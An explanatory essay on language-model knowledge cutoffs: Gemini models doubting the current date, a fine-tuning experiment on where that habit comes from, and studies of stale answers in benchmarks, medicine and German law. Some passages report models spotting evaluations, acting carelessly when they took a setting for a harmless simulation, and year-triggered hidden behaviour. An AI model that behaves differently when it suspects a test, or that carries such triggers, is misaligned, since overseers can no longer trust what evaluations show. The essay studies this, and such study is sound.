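The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to Gemini 3 a day early. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove that the year was 2025. Karpathy wrote that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". The model had no internet connection at first. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes how it accepted the date, expressed astonishment and apologized once it could look things up. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into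 ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that other users replied with similar stories, including arguments with language models over who a country's leader was.

Google's models had shown milder forms of this before. In April 2025 a developer noticed that Gemini 2.5 had described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to a fault in the user's system clock. When the developer asked about it, the model apologized and then wrote that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away. The reasoning quoted in the developer's forum post, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, contains no mention of tricks or tests. Later that year the programmer Simon Willison asked Google's image model Nano Banana for the key events of December 2024. It replied that the date was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

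Search results did not always convince Gemini 3 of the date. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro several questions and read the reasoning behind its answers. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth as head of the US Department of War, but its reasoning had treated the search results as possible satire or an alternate reality because they carried 2026 dates and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. When asked about the leading language models, it took GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both real products, for speculative names. When asked about a radio show that Vance had hosted from the White House, it concluded that the results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing how it handled future scenarios.

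One of those doubts is odd because Gemini 3 Pro had very probably learned that Trump and Vance won their election. They won in November 2024, two months before the model's listed cutoff, and the model still answered most questions about that month correctly on the news benchmark of Pęzik and colleagues. Yet its reasoning treated the result as part of a made-up story, perhaps because the article that mentioned it was dated 2026.

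The user's examples illustrate the behavior but aren't enough to tell how common it is. The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main drawback was the extra time and text the model used to build an elaborate hypothetical.

Products from other companies have also denied true news. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Wired asked several chatbots about the event, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity suggested that the reports came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. When the Review's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly.

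Columbia Journalism Review blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. That fits the evidence for ChatGPT well, because the model's weights can't have changed much in two days. Gemini's problem in February was different, because the search had worked and the articles were already in its context. Conflicts between facts learned in training and documents are common in language models, but Gemini's output expressed doubt that the documents came from the real world.

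### Suspicion of tests and the lack of real examples

One explanation is that Gemini 3 is quick to suspect a test whenever something looks odd, including the date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) supports this, quoting several passages in which the model's reasoning identifies its surroundings as artificial. In one safety test, the model was working at a simulated 6 a.m. and found that an email it had just sent was timestamped 8 a.m. It wrote that this "might be a simulation artifact" and carried on. Reviewers of text from the model's training also found that it sometimes produced emotional outbursts in situations that seemed contradictory or impossible. One of these includes the sentence "My trust in reality is fading".

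The suspicion was correct in the email test, which was a simulation. Developers train and test models on large numbers of invented scenarios, so a model could easily learn to treat an inconsistency as a sign that a scenario is invented. Such a model would see a user's insistence that it is 2025 as another inconsistency.

The other explanation is that real news from late 2025 resembles fiction in Gemini 3's pretraining text. Every mention of that period in the text was a forecast, a plan or fiction, and only the fiction described it in the past tense, as a news report from November 2025 does. The Stanford counts of years and tenses support this explanation, since they show how consistently training text presents later years as the future. The explanation doesn't require the model to be suspicious, so it also fits Gemini 2.5, which attributed the date to a clock error.

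This explanation applies to every language model, since they all have a cutoff and their training data contains only speculation about the months after it. If that were enough to produce date disbelief, all models would show it about equally. But Google DeepMind lists date confusion among the traits that set Gemini apart from other models.

The explanations can also both be partly true. A late date would look strange to a model that had seen no real examples of one, and a habit of suspicion would then lead the model to believe that someone is testing it.

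### How much evidence it takes to accept a date

A short calculation shows how a model could read several genuine articles and still reject them. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a prompt is real after some evidence has come in:

new odds = prior odds × P(evidence if real) / P(evidence if not real).

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a prompt dated 2026 is real, because nearly everything it saw about 2026 in training was speculation or fiction. It then reads a detailed news article that is 20 times more likely to appear if the prompt is real than if it is fake. The odds rise to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%, so the model should still consider the prompt probably fake despite this strong evidence. If the starting odds are 9 to 1 instead, the same article raises them to 180 to 1, a probability of over 99%.

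These numbers are invented, and a language model does not literally run this calculation. They show how much depends on the starting point.

More articles help only if they are independent. From odds of 1 to 99, a second article of the same strength would raise the probability to 80%, and a third to nearly 99%. But anyone who fakes one search result for a test will probably fake the rest to match. If the model assumes this, further articles are just as likely in a test as in reality, and the probability stays at 17% no matter how many the model finds.

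The better remedy is a more sensible prior, based on the share of prompts received after the model's release that are real. Training text is the wrong basis for this prior because it shows how people wrote about 2026 before 2026 came. Every ordinary conversation between Gemini 3 and a member of the public took place at least ten months after the model's listed cutoff, so a date well past the cutoff is normal. For a public product, prior odds of 9 to 1 that a prompt is real are much closer to the truth than 1 to 99, although a copy running in a developer's test laboratory would need different odds.

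Accepting every date without question is also risky. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* cites earlier work in which attackers could trigger hidden harmful behavior by changing the year a model took to be current. For most tasks, though, a model doesn't need to decide whether the date is real. The right summary of a 2026 document is the same whether the document is real or part of a test. Wrong guesses matter more when the model can act. Researchers who read Gemini's reasoning in behavioral tests found that it sometimes did things it shouldn't because it took the setting for a puzzle or a simulation without consequences.

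### What happened when Google DeepMind swapped the answers

In June 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an experiment on where models' disbelief about the date comes from. The team gave models 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. Another model judged whether each response, or the reasoning behind it, expressed doubt that it was 2026. The score is the percentage of cases in which either did.

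Gemini 3 Flash showed the trait after fine-tuning on Google's usual examples. Olmo 3, a later model from the Allen Institute, did not show it after its own fine-tuning. The two models differ in their pretraining, their fine-tuning prompts and the example answers to those prompts, so the team changed these one at a time. It took 10,000 of Olmo's fine-tuning prompts and prepared different sets of answers to them. One set was the original answers, written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and another came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

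The date disbelief remained with Gemini's answers but not with Olmo's answers to the same prompts. It also did not remain with answers from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

This is strong evidence that a lack of real examples doesn't fully explain the disbelief. Every run started from the same pretrained model, trained on the same text about 2025 and 2026, and the disbelief appeared or disappeared depending on the fine-tuning answers. Pretraining may make late dates look strange, but something in Gemini's example answers leads the model to doubt them openly.

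The team then looked for the answers responsible. When it mixed the two sets at random, the disbelief rose smoothly with the share of answers from Gemini, so a random 7% of the answers should account for about 7% of the effect. Next, the team picked out the 734 prompts, 7.3% of the total, for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Using Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the disbelief, and doing the reverse was enough to produce it.

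Deleting the same 734 prompts had almost no effect. A model trained on the remaining 9,266 Gemini answers still doubted the date.

That result is surprising, since deletion and replacement both remove all of Gemini's date-related answers. But replacement also adds Olmo's answers, which show the model how to respond when a date comes up. After deletion, the model has no such examples and has to rely on the rest of Gemini's answers, which apparently still lead it to doubt the date. Google DeepMind could not determine how. The remaining answers may contain traces of the behavior too mild for the filter to catch, or the model may infer from their general character what kind of assistant it is and behave accordingly.

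In 2,327 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. These answers affected the date disbelief no more than their share would predict, whereas they should have had an outsized effect if a broad suspicion of tests were the cause. Answers involving refusals or role-play had no special effect either. The method can detect a broad cause when there is one, since almost all of these changes affected blackmail, another trait that the team studied.

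On this evidence, the disbelief is mainly a learned way of responding to dates, which the model then explains as suspicion of a test. The experiment was limited to one pretrained model and 10,000 prompts, with another model doing the scoring, and the team describes the work as an informal update. A companion post, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, strengthens the case that the habit comes from fine-tuning. It compares Gemini models that had only pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers with the finished models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two groups behaved very similarly on safety tests, including in how often they recognized an evaluation. So the outbursts that reviewers found in Gemini 3 Pro's training text are probably more a symptom of the habit than its source.

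The experiment also suggests how one model could pass the habit to the next. Developers often use an existing model to write the example answers for a new one, and here the new model picked up some of the older one's disbelief. An answer written in 2025 by a model that placed the present in 2024 could teach its successor to do the same. The lesson for developers is to write good answers to prompts with recent dates, since filtering out the bad ones doesn't work. In the meantime, instructions can help. Google advises developers who use Gemini 3 Flash for time-sensitive questions to remind it of the current year and state its knowledge cutoff.

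### Estimating the date without any clues

A model with no date in its context and no way to look one up can still do better than repeat the most common year in its fine-tuning examples. In *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, sphelps asked several models to treat the conversation as their only sample of the world after their training and to infer what they could from it, including the date. The models' answers cited details of their standing instructions as a basis for these inferences, but the post includes no direct evidence that the details were real.

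A model without even such details can start from its own memory and add what is generally true of language models:

estimated date = apparent cutoff + correction for thin recent data + time to release + average time in use.

Suppose a model's knowledge seems to fade in August 2025. If thin coverage of the last months makes the cutoff look four months too early, the real cutoff is December 2025. If testing and release take another five months, the model comes out in May 2026. If people then use it evenly for a year, the average conversation takes place six months after release, in November 2026. The best estimate of the current date is therefore 15 months after the model's knowledge seems to fade.

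Under the same assumptions, the model's conversations run from May 2026 to May 2027, and eight of those twelve months fall in 2026. The model should therefore give 2026 a probability of about two thirds and 2027 about one third. It should give 2025 a probability of zero, although it would probably name that year if it went by its training text.

The estimate depends most on how long the model stays in use. If people use it twice as heavily in the first six months as in the last six, the average date of use is only one month earlier, October 2026. If it stays in use for two years instead of one, the average moves to May 2027 and the most likely year changes. A model's training data can't show how long that model will be used, and the gaps between cutoff and release that it does include are those of older models. Using GPT-4's 18-month gap, for example, would make the estimate more than a year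 too late.

The model should revise this estimate using any clue in the conversation. For example, if the user mentions something that happened in January 2027, the conversation must fall between January and May, and the estimate moves from November to about the beginning of March. If the standing instructions give today's date, the model should use it.

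## How fast accuracy falls as the world moves on

The simplest way to estimate how quickly a model's answers expire is to assume that facts of one kind change at a constant rate. Each of them then has the same chance of changing in any given week, no matter how long it has been true. If r is the rate per year, the share of facts that has drifted after a knowledge lag of L years is

1 − e^(−rL).

If a kind of fact lasts D years on average, its rate r is 1/D. Offices that people hold for an average of four years therefore have a rate of 0.25, and about 22% of them have a new holder one year after the cutoff. For offices that people hold for an average of 18 months, the rate is 0.67 and the share is about 49%.

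| Lag | Example | Four-year offices | 18-month posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | GPT-6.2 Astra at its release | 12% | 28% |
| 12 months | – | 22% | 49% |
| 17 months | Claude Fable 5 in June 2027 | 30% | 61% |
| 43 months | Llama 2 in April 2026 | 59% | 91% |

The share of outdated answers grows more slowly as time passes, because an answer can become outdated only once. In the second year another 22% of the four-year offices change hands, but this adds errors only among the 78% for which the model was still right.

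Real offices don't follow the constant-rate formula exactly. If every holder served four years and handovers were spread evenly over time, 25% of the answers would be out of date after one year and all of them after four, whereas the formula gives 63% after four years. A mixture of fast-changing and slow-changing facts also departs from the formula, because the fast-changing ones go out of date first. If some questions are about permanent facts, such as birthplaces, the share of outdated answers never reaches 100%.

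The formula covers only questions that already had an answer at the cutoff. Nobody can learn who won last Saturday's match from text that ends in June. For questions about events, what matters is the date of the event, t:

accuracy(t) = k(t) + (1 − k(t)) · g(t).

Here k(t) is the share of answers the model has learned, and g(t) is its chance of being right about the rest, by luck, by inference or because little has changed. In the simplest case, k is constant up to the cutoff and zero afterward. If g is constant too, accuracy drops to g at the cutoff and stays there. Researchers have found single drops, gradual declines and sometimes no decline, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in g.

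### Loss on later text

*Mind the Gap* (2021) compares 11 language models trained on text from different periods and tested on the same text from 2018 and 2019. The researchers moved the training period back six months at a time, as far as September 2012. Perplexity on the test text kept rising as the gap between training and test periods widened. Every model had the same amount of training text, so the models trained on older text didn't do worse for lack of material.

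Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, applied a similar measure to newer models. Perplexity is hard to compare between models that split text into different tokens, so they divided by characters instead:

bits per character = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) / number of characters.

A higher value means that the model predicts the text less well. The value rose for later BBC news articles but stayed flat for new Wikipedia articles. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o classify about 500 items from the two sources. About 98% of the Wikipedia articles were about historical matters, while 92% of the BBC items covered recent events. A newly written Wikipedia article, on the history of India for example, may contain no new information.

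On research preprints, the models' loss fell sharply around March 2024, meaning they predicted later papers better than earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that scientists had started to write more like language models, since ChatGPT use peaked at about that time. If so, loss can fall on later text for reasons unrelated to knowledge of the world.

Larger models' loss on Wikipedia also tended to rise faster, with a correlation of 0.50 between model size and how fast loss rose. But the correlation was −0.04 on BBC text, which has the most news in it, so the Wikipedia result is poor evidence that large models become outdated faster.

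### Memory for dated facts

A more direct test is to ask for a fact with a known date. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly US figures on GDP growth, inflation, unemployment and industrial production from the 1940s onward. They asked each question ten times, averaged the answers and compared them with the official figures.

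Claude's memory was best for the recent past. Its typical error (root mean squared error) fell from 0.67 percentage points for the 1940s to 0.07 for the 2010s on the unemployment rate, and from 4.37 to 1.07 on GDP growth. Part of the improvement may be because the economy used to fluctuate more, which made earlier figures harder to recall by following a smooth trend. For most of the four series, errors roughly doubled again over the last year before the April 2024 cutoff. That result rests on a moving window of only six quarters, but it is consistent with training data's thin coverage of the final months before a model's cutoff.

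Statistics also go out of date in a way the officeholder formula misses, because agencies revise them. The first estimate of a quarter's GDP growth gets news coverage that later revisions mostly don't. When Crane and colleagues asked Claude for the fully revised figure, a mixture of 59% revised figure and 41% first estimate best fitted its answers for 1980 to 2019.

For slow-moving figures, a model can also be right without knowing anything recent. Qian and colleagues found that picking the option closest to last month's value correctly answers 47% of their numerical questions. In their set of Federal Reserve rate decisions, "unchanged" is right for 78% of the months. Because g is high on such questions, they dropped the numerical questions that picking the closest option answers correctly, and gave rate rises, cuts and holds equal weight. With these changes, GPT-5 scored 33% on questions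 about the period after its measured boundary, not far above chance.

Missing knowledge can also lead a model to reject something true. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models detect invented citations. Four of nine models from companies other than Anthropic (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick) flagged real papers as false much more often when the papers were from 2024 and 2025. Their rates rose by 35 to 62 percentage points. Rewording the prompt moved the rate on recent papers by 10 to 37 points, so the size of the rise depends heavily on the wording.

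### Predicting later events

Forecasting questions test what a model can still do with old knowledge. Zhu and colleagues used questions from the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, such as which range the US president's approval rating would fall into on a given day. They counted everything before a model's release as its past and everything after as its future.

Zhu and colleagues define nostalgia bias as excessive reliance on older data. They tested for it by comparing each model's accuracy on questions from the 20 months before its release with its accuracy on older questions. Of 30 models, 13 did significantly better on questions from 20 to 40 months before release, 17 on those from 40 to 60 months before, and 21 on those from 60 to 80 months before. The researchers conclude that models understand the world of about 2015 best.

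The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Llama 2's training text ends ten months before its release, so half of its "recent" window falls after that text ends. This doesn't explain why the number of models rises with distance, since all three older windows end well before most models' cutoffs. But the older questions may have been easier.

Accuracy after release looks more like a single drop than a gradual decline. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 60% of questions from before its release, 39% of those from May and June 2023, and 36% of those from July and August 2024. The November 2023 version fell from 66% to 45% immediately after release, and was at 43% more than half a year later.

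Zhu and colleagues also report that newer versions in the GPT, Claude and Gemini series lose accuracy faster. For the two GPT-4 versions, the formula above suggests that this is because the newer one had learned more about the past, so its accuracy had further to fall when the questions moved beyond its training. Despite its faster decline, the newer version averaged 42% over the ten months for which both have results after release, compared with 39% for the older one.

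Forecasting sites have few questions for some periods, and their mix of topics shifts. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, avoided these problems by generating questions from daily news. For each day from January 2020 to December 2024, they chose six articles from outlets such as CNN and NPR, and had GPT-4 or GPT-4o write two yes/no and two multiple-choice questions about each. Another model scored the questions on seven criteria, including whether anyone could have answered them before the article was published. The resulting benchmark, Daily Oracle, had 31,510 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the eight models tested.

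| Model | Stated cutoff | Question type | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | yes/no | 81 | 80 | 78 | 74 | 64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | multiple choice | 77 | 78 | 74 | 69 | 62 |
| GPT-4 | Apr 2023 | yes/no | 70 | 66 | 60 | 61 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | Apr 2023 | multiple choice | 71 | 71 | 67 | 56 | 52 |
| GPT-3.5 | Sep 2021 | yes/no | 63 | 60 | 59 | 57 | 56 |
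| GPT-3.5 | Sep 2021 | multiple choice | 50 | 50 | 44 | 41 | 43 |

Accuracy falls for every model, but the cutoff explains only part of the fall. Claude lost about seven points between 2020 and 2023, all of it before its training text ended. Five of the eight models have a known cutoff. Comparing each one's accuracy before and after its cutoff, on multiple-choice and yes/no questions separately, gives ten comparisons, and accuracy fell faster after the cutoff in six of them. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by 4% a year before its cutoff and 19% a year after, but its yes/no accuracy fell faster before the cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar pattern for medical questions, with accuracy falling roughly in a straight line and no sharp drop at the cutoff.

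Dai and colleagues noticed that every model's accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021, whatever the model's cutoff. They suggest that training collections contain too much text from before that date. The same pattern would appear if later questions were harder, and one of their tests makes that possibility hard to dismiss. When they put the source article in the model's context, so that it only had to read the answer, accuracy rose to around 90%, but for most models it still declined over the years. Dai and colleagues think the models read later news less well because the models' language is out of date, but a gradual change in the questions could also explain the decline.

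### Results for 2026 models

An older model that learned nothing about the events can help separate the two explanations, because its score on the same questions is an estimate of g. Li and colleagues used this check for both their multiple-choice questions and their questions about company earnings. For the earnings questions, they asked several 2026 models for the earnings per share that 50 large American companies had reported for particular quarters, and accepted answers within 5 cents or 10%, whichever was larger.

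GPT-5.6 Sol got 87% of company results right when they were published before its knowledge began to fade, and 31% when they were published after its measured boundary. The older model, Qwen2.5-72B, dropped by about nine points. Subtracting that drop from Sol's 56-point loss leaves about 47 points that probably reflect missing knowledge. Claude Haiku 5.5 fell from 40% to 30%, hardly more than the older model did.

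The researchers then gave the models each company's recent accounts and guidance, up to the day before the quarter began, and asked for a forecast instead. Sol's average error more than doubled across the same two periods, from 0.14% of the share price to 0.30%. The older model's error grew just as much, so the later quarters were harder to forecast with or without recent knowledge, and Sol's larger error is not by itself evidence of a severe loss of forecasting ability.

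The result was different when the models ranked 30 American stocks and funds by expected return. Relative to the older model, all four of the 2026 models tested did worse after their boundaries than before their knowledge began to fade. Their average rank correlation fell by 0.33 relative to the older model's. On Chinese assets, the fall was 0.05, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The models probably did well earlier in the American test partly because they had memorized how the prices moved.

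Accuracy can be lower on newer questions even when their answers don't change over time. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on riddles, ciphers and logic problems from a puzzle website. Every model did worse on puzzles posted from May 2026 onward than on those from 2020 or earlier. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 77% to 67%, and Grok 4.7's from 57% to 32%.

Harder puzzles are at least as likely as missing knowledge to explain the lower scores on recent puzzles. Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also did worse on them, though their stated cutoffs are in June 2026, the last month of the puzzle collection. Having seen only the older puzzles in training therefore does not easily explain their drops. There were only 56 recent puzzles, and only three of the nine drops exceed twice their standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Two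 of those three belong to Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5.

### The same papers, two kinds of question

Researchers often treat a fall in accuracy after the cutoff as a sign of contamination, meaning the model saw the earlier test questions in training and remembered the answers. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) challenged this by writing two kinds of question about the same papers.

The researchers gathered 20,277 mathematics and physics preprints from May 2023 to June 2025 and had o4-mini turn theorems from some of them into problems that take more than five steps to solve. After filtering and human checks, 1,643 problems remained. Eight models with cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025 then answered them. Accuracy was on average 2.2 percentage points higher on problems from papers after the cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.8), rather than lower as expected.

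In the second kind of question, the models had to fill in five important terms that o4-mini had removed from a paper's abstract. This time accuracy fell slightly after the cutoff, by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a related collection of mathematics papers, three other models lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewriting, which makes the source paper harder to recognize. To check this, they took 40 papers known to be in OLMo2-7B's training data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the rewritten problems. Rewriting also removed the clear decline that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown on a set of programming problems.

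Questions written by models can still detect a knowledge cutoff. Models wrote the Daily Oracle questions and many of the financial questions that Li and colleagues used, and accuracy fell on both. Whether the solver needs the source seems to matter more than whether a model wrote the question. A theorem published in 2025 was just as true in 2023, and a capable model can derive it from the information in the problem, but it can't derive who won an election that way. So g can be high for the theorems, while for the election it is close to chance.

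Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. They rewrote multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia but kept the answer options. GPT-4o-mini lost 7.6 points after its cutoff on the original questions and 5.0 on the rewritten ones. GPT-4 lost 1.0 point on the original questions but gained 2.8 on the rewritten ones, which is harder to explain. Differences of this size could easily come from the choice of questions. The researchers suspect that scores were higher on recent papers because more trivial papers now appear, which would make the later problems easier.

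### Outdated answer keys

The tests discussed so far had accurate answer keys. But many widely used tests have fixed answer keys, which go out of date just as a model's knowledge does. SelfAware, a set of questions from 2023, lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong.

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2026) examined five such tests. They selected the questions whose answers can change, searched the web for the current answers and compared these with the keys as of July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of these answers were out of date. Solving the constant-rate formula for r turns each share into an average life for the answers.

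| Test | Released | Expired answers | Implied average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Jul 2017 | 37% | 17 years |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 64% | 6 years |
| Natural Questions | Jul 2019 | 24% | 22 years |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 37% | 7 years |
| SelfAware | Jul 2023 | 28% | 6 years |

These lifetimes differ by a factor of almost four, so there is no single rate at which changeable facts go out of date. The figures are also rough. SelfAware took questions from older collections, so some of its answers had more than two years to expire. And when people checked a sample of the current answers from the automated search, about one in ten was wrong, which would make some answers that are still correct look outdated.

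Outdated answer keys lower scores most for models that know the new answers. Jiang and colleagues calculated how often a model was marked wrong for giving the current answer. This happened on 9% to 15% of the changeable questions for Llama 2, depending on the test, and on 17% to 24% for GPT-4o-mini. The highest figure is suspicious, because a current answer can be marked wrong only where the key has expired. On Natural Questions, the key had expired for 24.2% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini lost points on 24.1%. It would have needed to know almost every new answer, which is unlikely for a small model. Some of the mismatches probably come from differences in wording.

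Even so, a test with an answer key from 2019 clearly favors a model whose knowledge stopped in 2019 over one that has learned about the years since. Someone who compares the two may conclude that the newer model is less reliable about facts, when its answers are only more up to date than the key.

### What a decay curve measures

A decay curve gives one model's accuracy on one set of questions, ordered by date. Part of any slope may come from changes in the questions over that period rather than a loss of knowledge, as Sol's earnings forecasts show. The best available check is an older model's score on the same questions, but few published curves include one.

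Dai and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers, so the curve doesn't separate the two. Mixtral-8x7B, which refused 14% to 28% of the questions, scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on the yes/no questions.

The slope also doesn't show how many wrong answers a particular person will get, because that depends on what they ask. Suppose a model knew every answer at its cutoff, and a user asks it 100 questions a year later. If 80 are about things that never change, 15 about four-year offices and 5 about 18-month posts, the formula predicts about six outdated answers. If a reporter asks the same model 100 questions about 18-month posts alone, the formula predicts about 49 outdated answers.

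## Outdated answers in medicine, law, software and news

Outdated answers about medicine, law and software can pass unnoticed because many questions in these fields seem to have answers that don't change. A tenant who asks whether an email is enough to contest an eviction, for example, probably expects a fixed rule and is unlikely to mention a date or wonder when the model's training text ended. Someone who asks for the name of the German chancellor knows that the answer can change. Chatbots have still given old answers to questions about the news, even though people know that they need current information.

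### Medical guidelines

Medical societies revise their treatment guidelines as new drugs and trial results appear. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, for example, issued guidelines in 2018, 2022 and 2024, and changed its recommendations as new weight-loss drugs came onto the market. The old versions stay online, as do the papers and lecture notes that cite them.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* introduces a test of such changes called TempoMed-Bench. The researchers collected about 23,000 articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, and used a language model to sort them into 3,411 series, each with guidelines from one organization on one topic. They had models find recommendations that changed between versions and write an exam question about each, for a total of 721 questions. Every question has five options: the current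 recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible treatments that match neither version, and "I don't know".

These options separate stale recall from other mistakes. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% and the two other treatments 3% combined. The outdated recommendation made up 84% of its wrong treatment choices, compared with the roughly one third expected if it had picked among the wrong treatments at random. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the share was 64%. GPT-5 made fewer mistakes than Llama, but a larger share of them were answers that used to be right.

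Accuracy declines steadily as guidelines get newer, rather than dropping suddenly at the cutoff. The researchers suspect that training text contains less about recent guidelines. That would explain a decline before the cutoff, but not why models still correctly answer many questions about guidelines published after it. Some of the recommendations in those guidelines had probably appeared in trial reports or other societies' guidelines before the cutoff.

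*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* (2025) found a much sharper difference. It tested models on 363 multiple-choice questions about advice that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of an American guideline on treating Covid-19. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose training text ends before the newer version, did significantly worse than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which all scored over 90%. The paper concludes that the gain comes from newer training text, not just model size.

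The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion, because the models with later cutoffs were also more capable. Llama 3.3 70B has five times as many parameters as Llama 2 13B. A single guideline also can't show whether accuracy declines gradually from one guideline year to the next. But both studies may be right about their own questions. Doctors and journalists wrote so much about Covid-19 treatment that new advice could spread through the training text within months, while new advice on a rare disease might take years.

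Users sometimes need the outdated recommendation, for example to judge whether a patient's treatment in 2018 followed the guidelines of the time. When the TempoMed-Bench questions named the year of the older guideline, models were 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. The researchers suggest that models may forget older knowledge during training. Models may also ignore the year in the question and give the newest recommendation they have learned.

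The researchers also found that models are poor at connecting recommendations to dates. For each year from 2000 to 2026, they asked whether an old and a new recommendation each held under the latest guideline at the time. GPT-5's answers changed at the right year in fewer than 4% of cases, and in 78% they followed no coherent pattern. The scoring is demanding because each case takes 54 answers, but a model that reliably knew when the guideline changed would pass.

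An ordinary health question may contain no hint of a date. While testing Llama 3.1 70B, Pęzik and colleagues asked indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood needed any intervention. The model applied higher limits from outdated American standards and didn't warn that they might have changed. The European Union had adopted 15 micrograms as its limit in February 2024, after the model's stated cutoff. The problem is partly geographic, since even current American standards don't govern European factories. Still, someone using the answer to check a lab result would have seen that the result was below the stated limit and had no reason to look further.

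### Amended statutes

Laws change on a fixed day, and sometimes only a phrase changes. Before 1 January 2025, Section 574b of the German Civil Code required tenants to object to a termination in writing, which meant a letter signed by hand. Since then it has required only "text form", so an email is enough. The section number is the same, and years of court decisions, advice pages and template letters that cite it are still based on the old rule.

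In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) built 312 questions around changes like this one. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro dated versions of six German statutes and had it write short legal cases. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer rejected more than half of the 697 drafts, some because the result was the same under the old and new law. In one of the remaining questions, a landlord rejects an objection his tenant emailed on 20 February 2025 because it lacks a handwritten signature, which the law still required two months earlier but no longer did.

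In 115 of the questions, the law changed after 1 November 2024, a date the researchers treat as later than the cutoffs of ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Both models answered from stored knowledge, then with web search, and then with paragraphs from a collection of dated statutes. Another model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192. The table gives the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome and, after the slash, the percentage with fully correct reasoning.

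| Information available | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge only | 40 / 0 | 24 / 0 |
| Web search | 47 / 3 | 63 / 17 |
| Dated statutes, found by similar wording | 83 / 50 | 87 / 51 |
| Dated statutes, found by table of contents | 83 / 46 | 83 / 50 |

Many of the questions ask whether something was lawful or valid, so random guessing would get about half of those right. Both models did worse than that when answering from stored knowledge. Outdated recall would produce this result, because the researchers chose cases in which the old rule leads to the wrong answer.

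ChatGPT-5.1 declined no questions, and Claude declined 22. Both models had instructions to rely only on the legal texts provided and to say so if the information was insufficient. When tested on stored knowledge alone, they received no texts, so declining would have been the correct response to every question.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and apply today's law to an old case. In another question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 although a judge is available. That was unlawful at the time, but an amendment in August 2017 allowed the police to order such samples themselves. Prior and colleagues tested three newer models on 113 cases that depend on one earlier provision. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome in 35% of them from stored knowledge, 64% with web search and about 80% with the dated statutes. ChatGPT-5.2 did no better with web search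 (47%) than from stored knowledge (50%).

With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) on cases set after October 2014 than on earlier ones. Without web search, there was no significant difference. The researchers think search results favor the current text of a law, so searching for an old case can bring up the wrong version.

The researchers' own remedy is a system that reads the date from the question, discards every version of the law that was not in force on that day, and then searches the rest for relevant paragraphs. When the researchers removed the date filter, accuracy dropped substantially. The search method made no significant difference on the questions about recent amendments.

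Real clients would be harder to help than the test cases, which all include the date of the events in a form that a simple text pattern can find. A tenant who writes "my landlord has just given me notice" provides no date to match, so the system would need today's date and a way to detect that it matters. The statute collection also suited the test because the questions came from the same kind of dated text.

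### Software libraries

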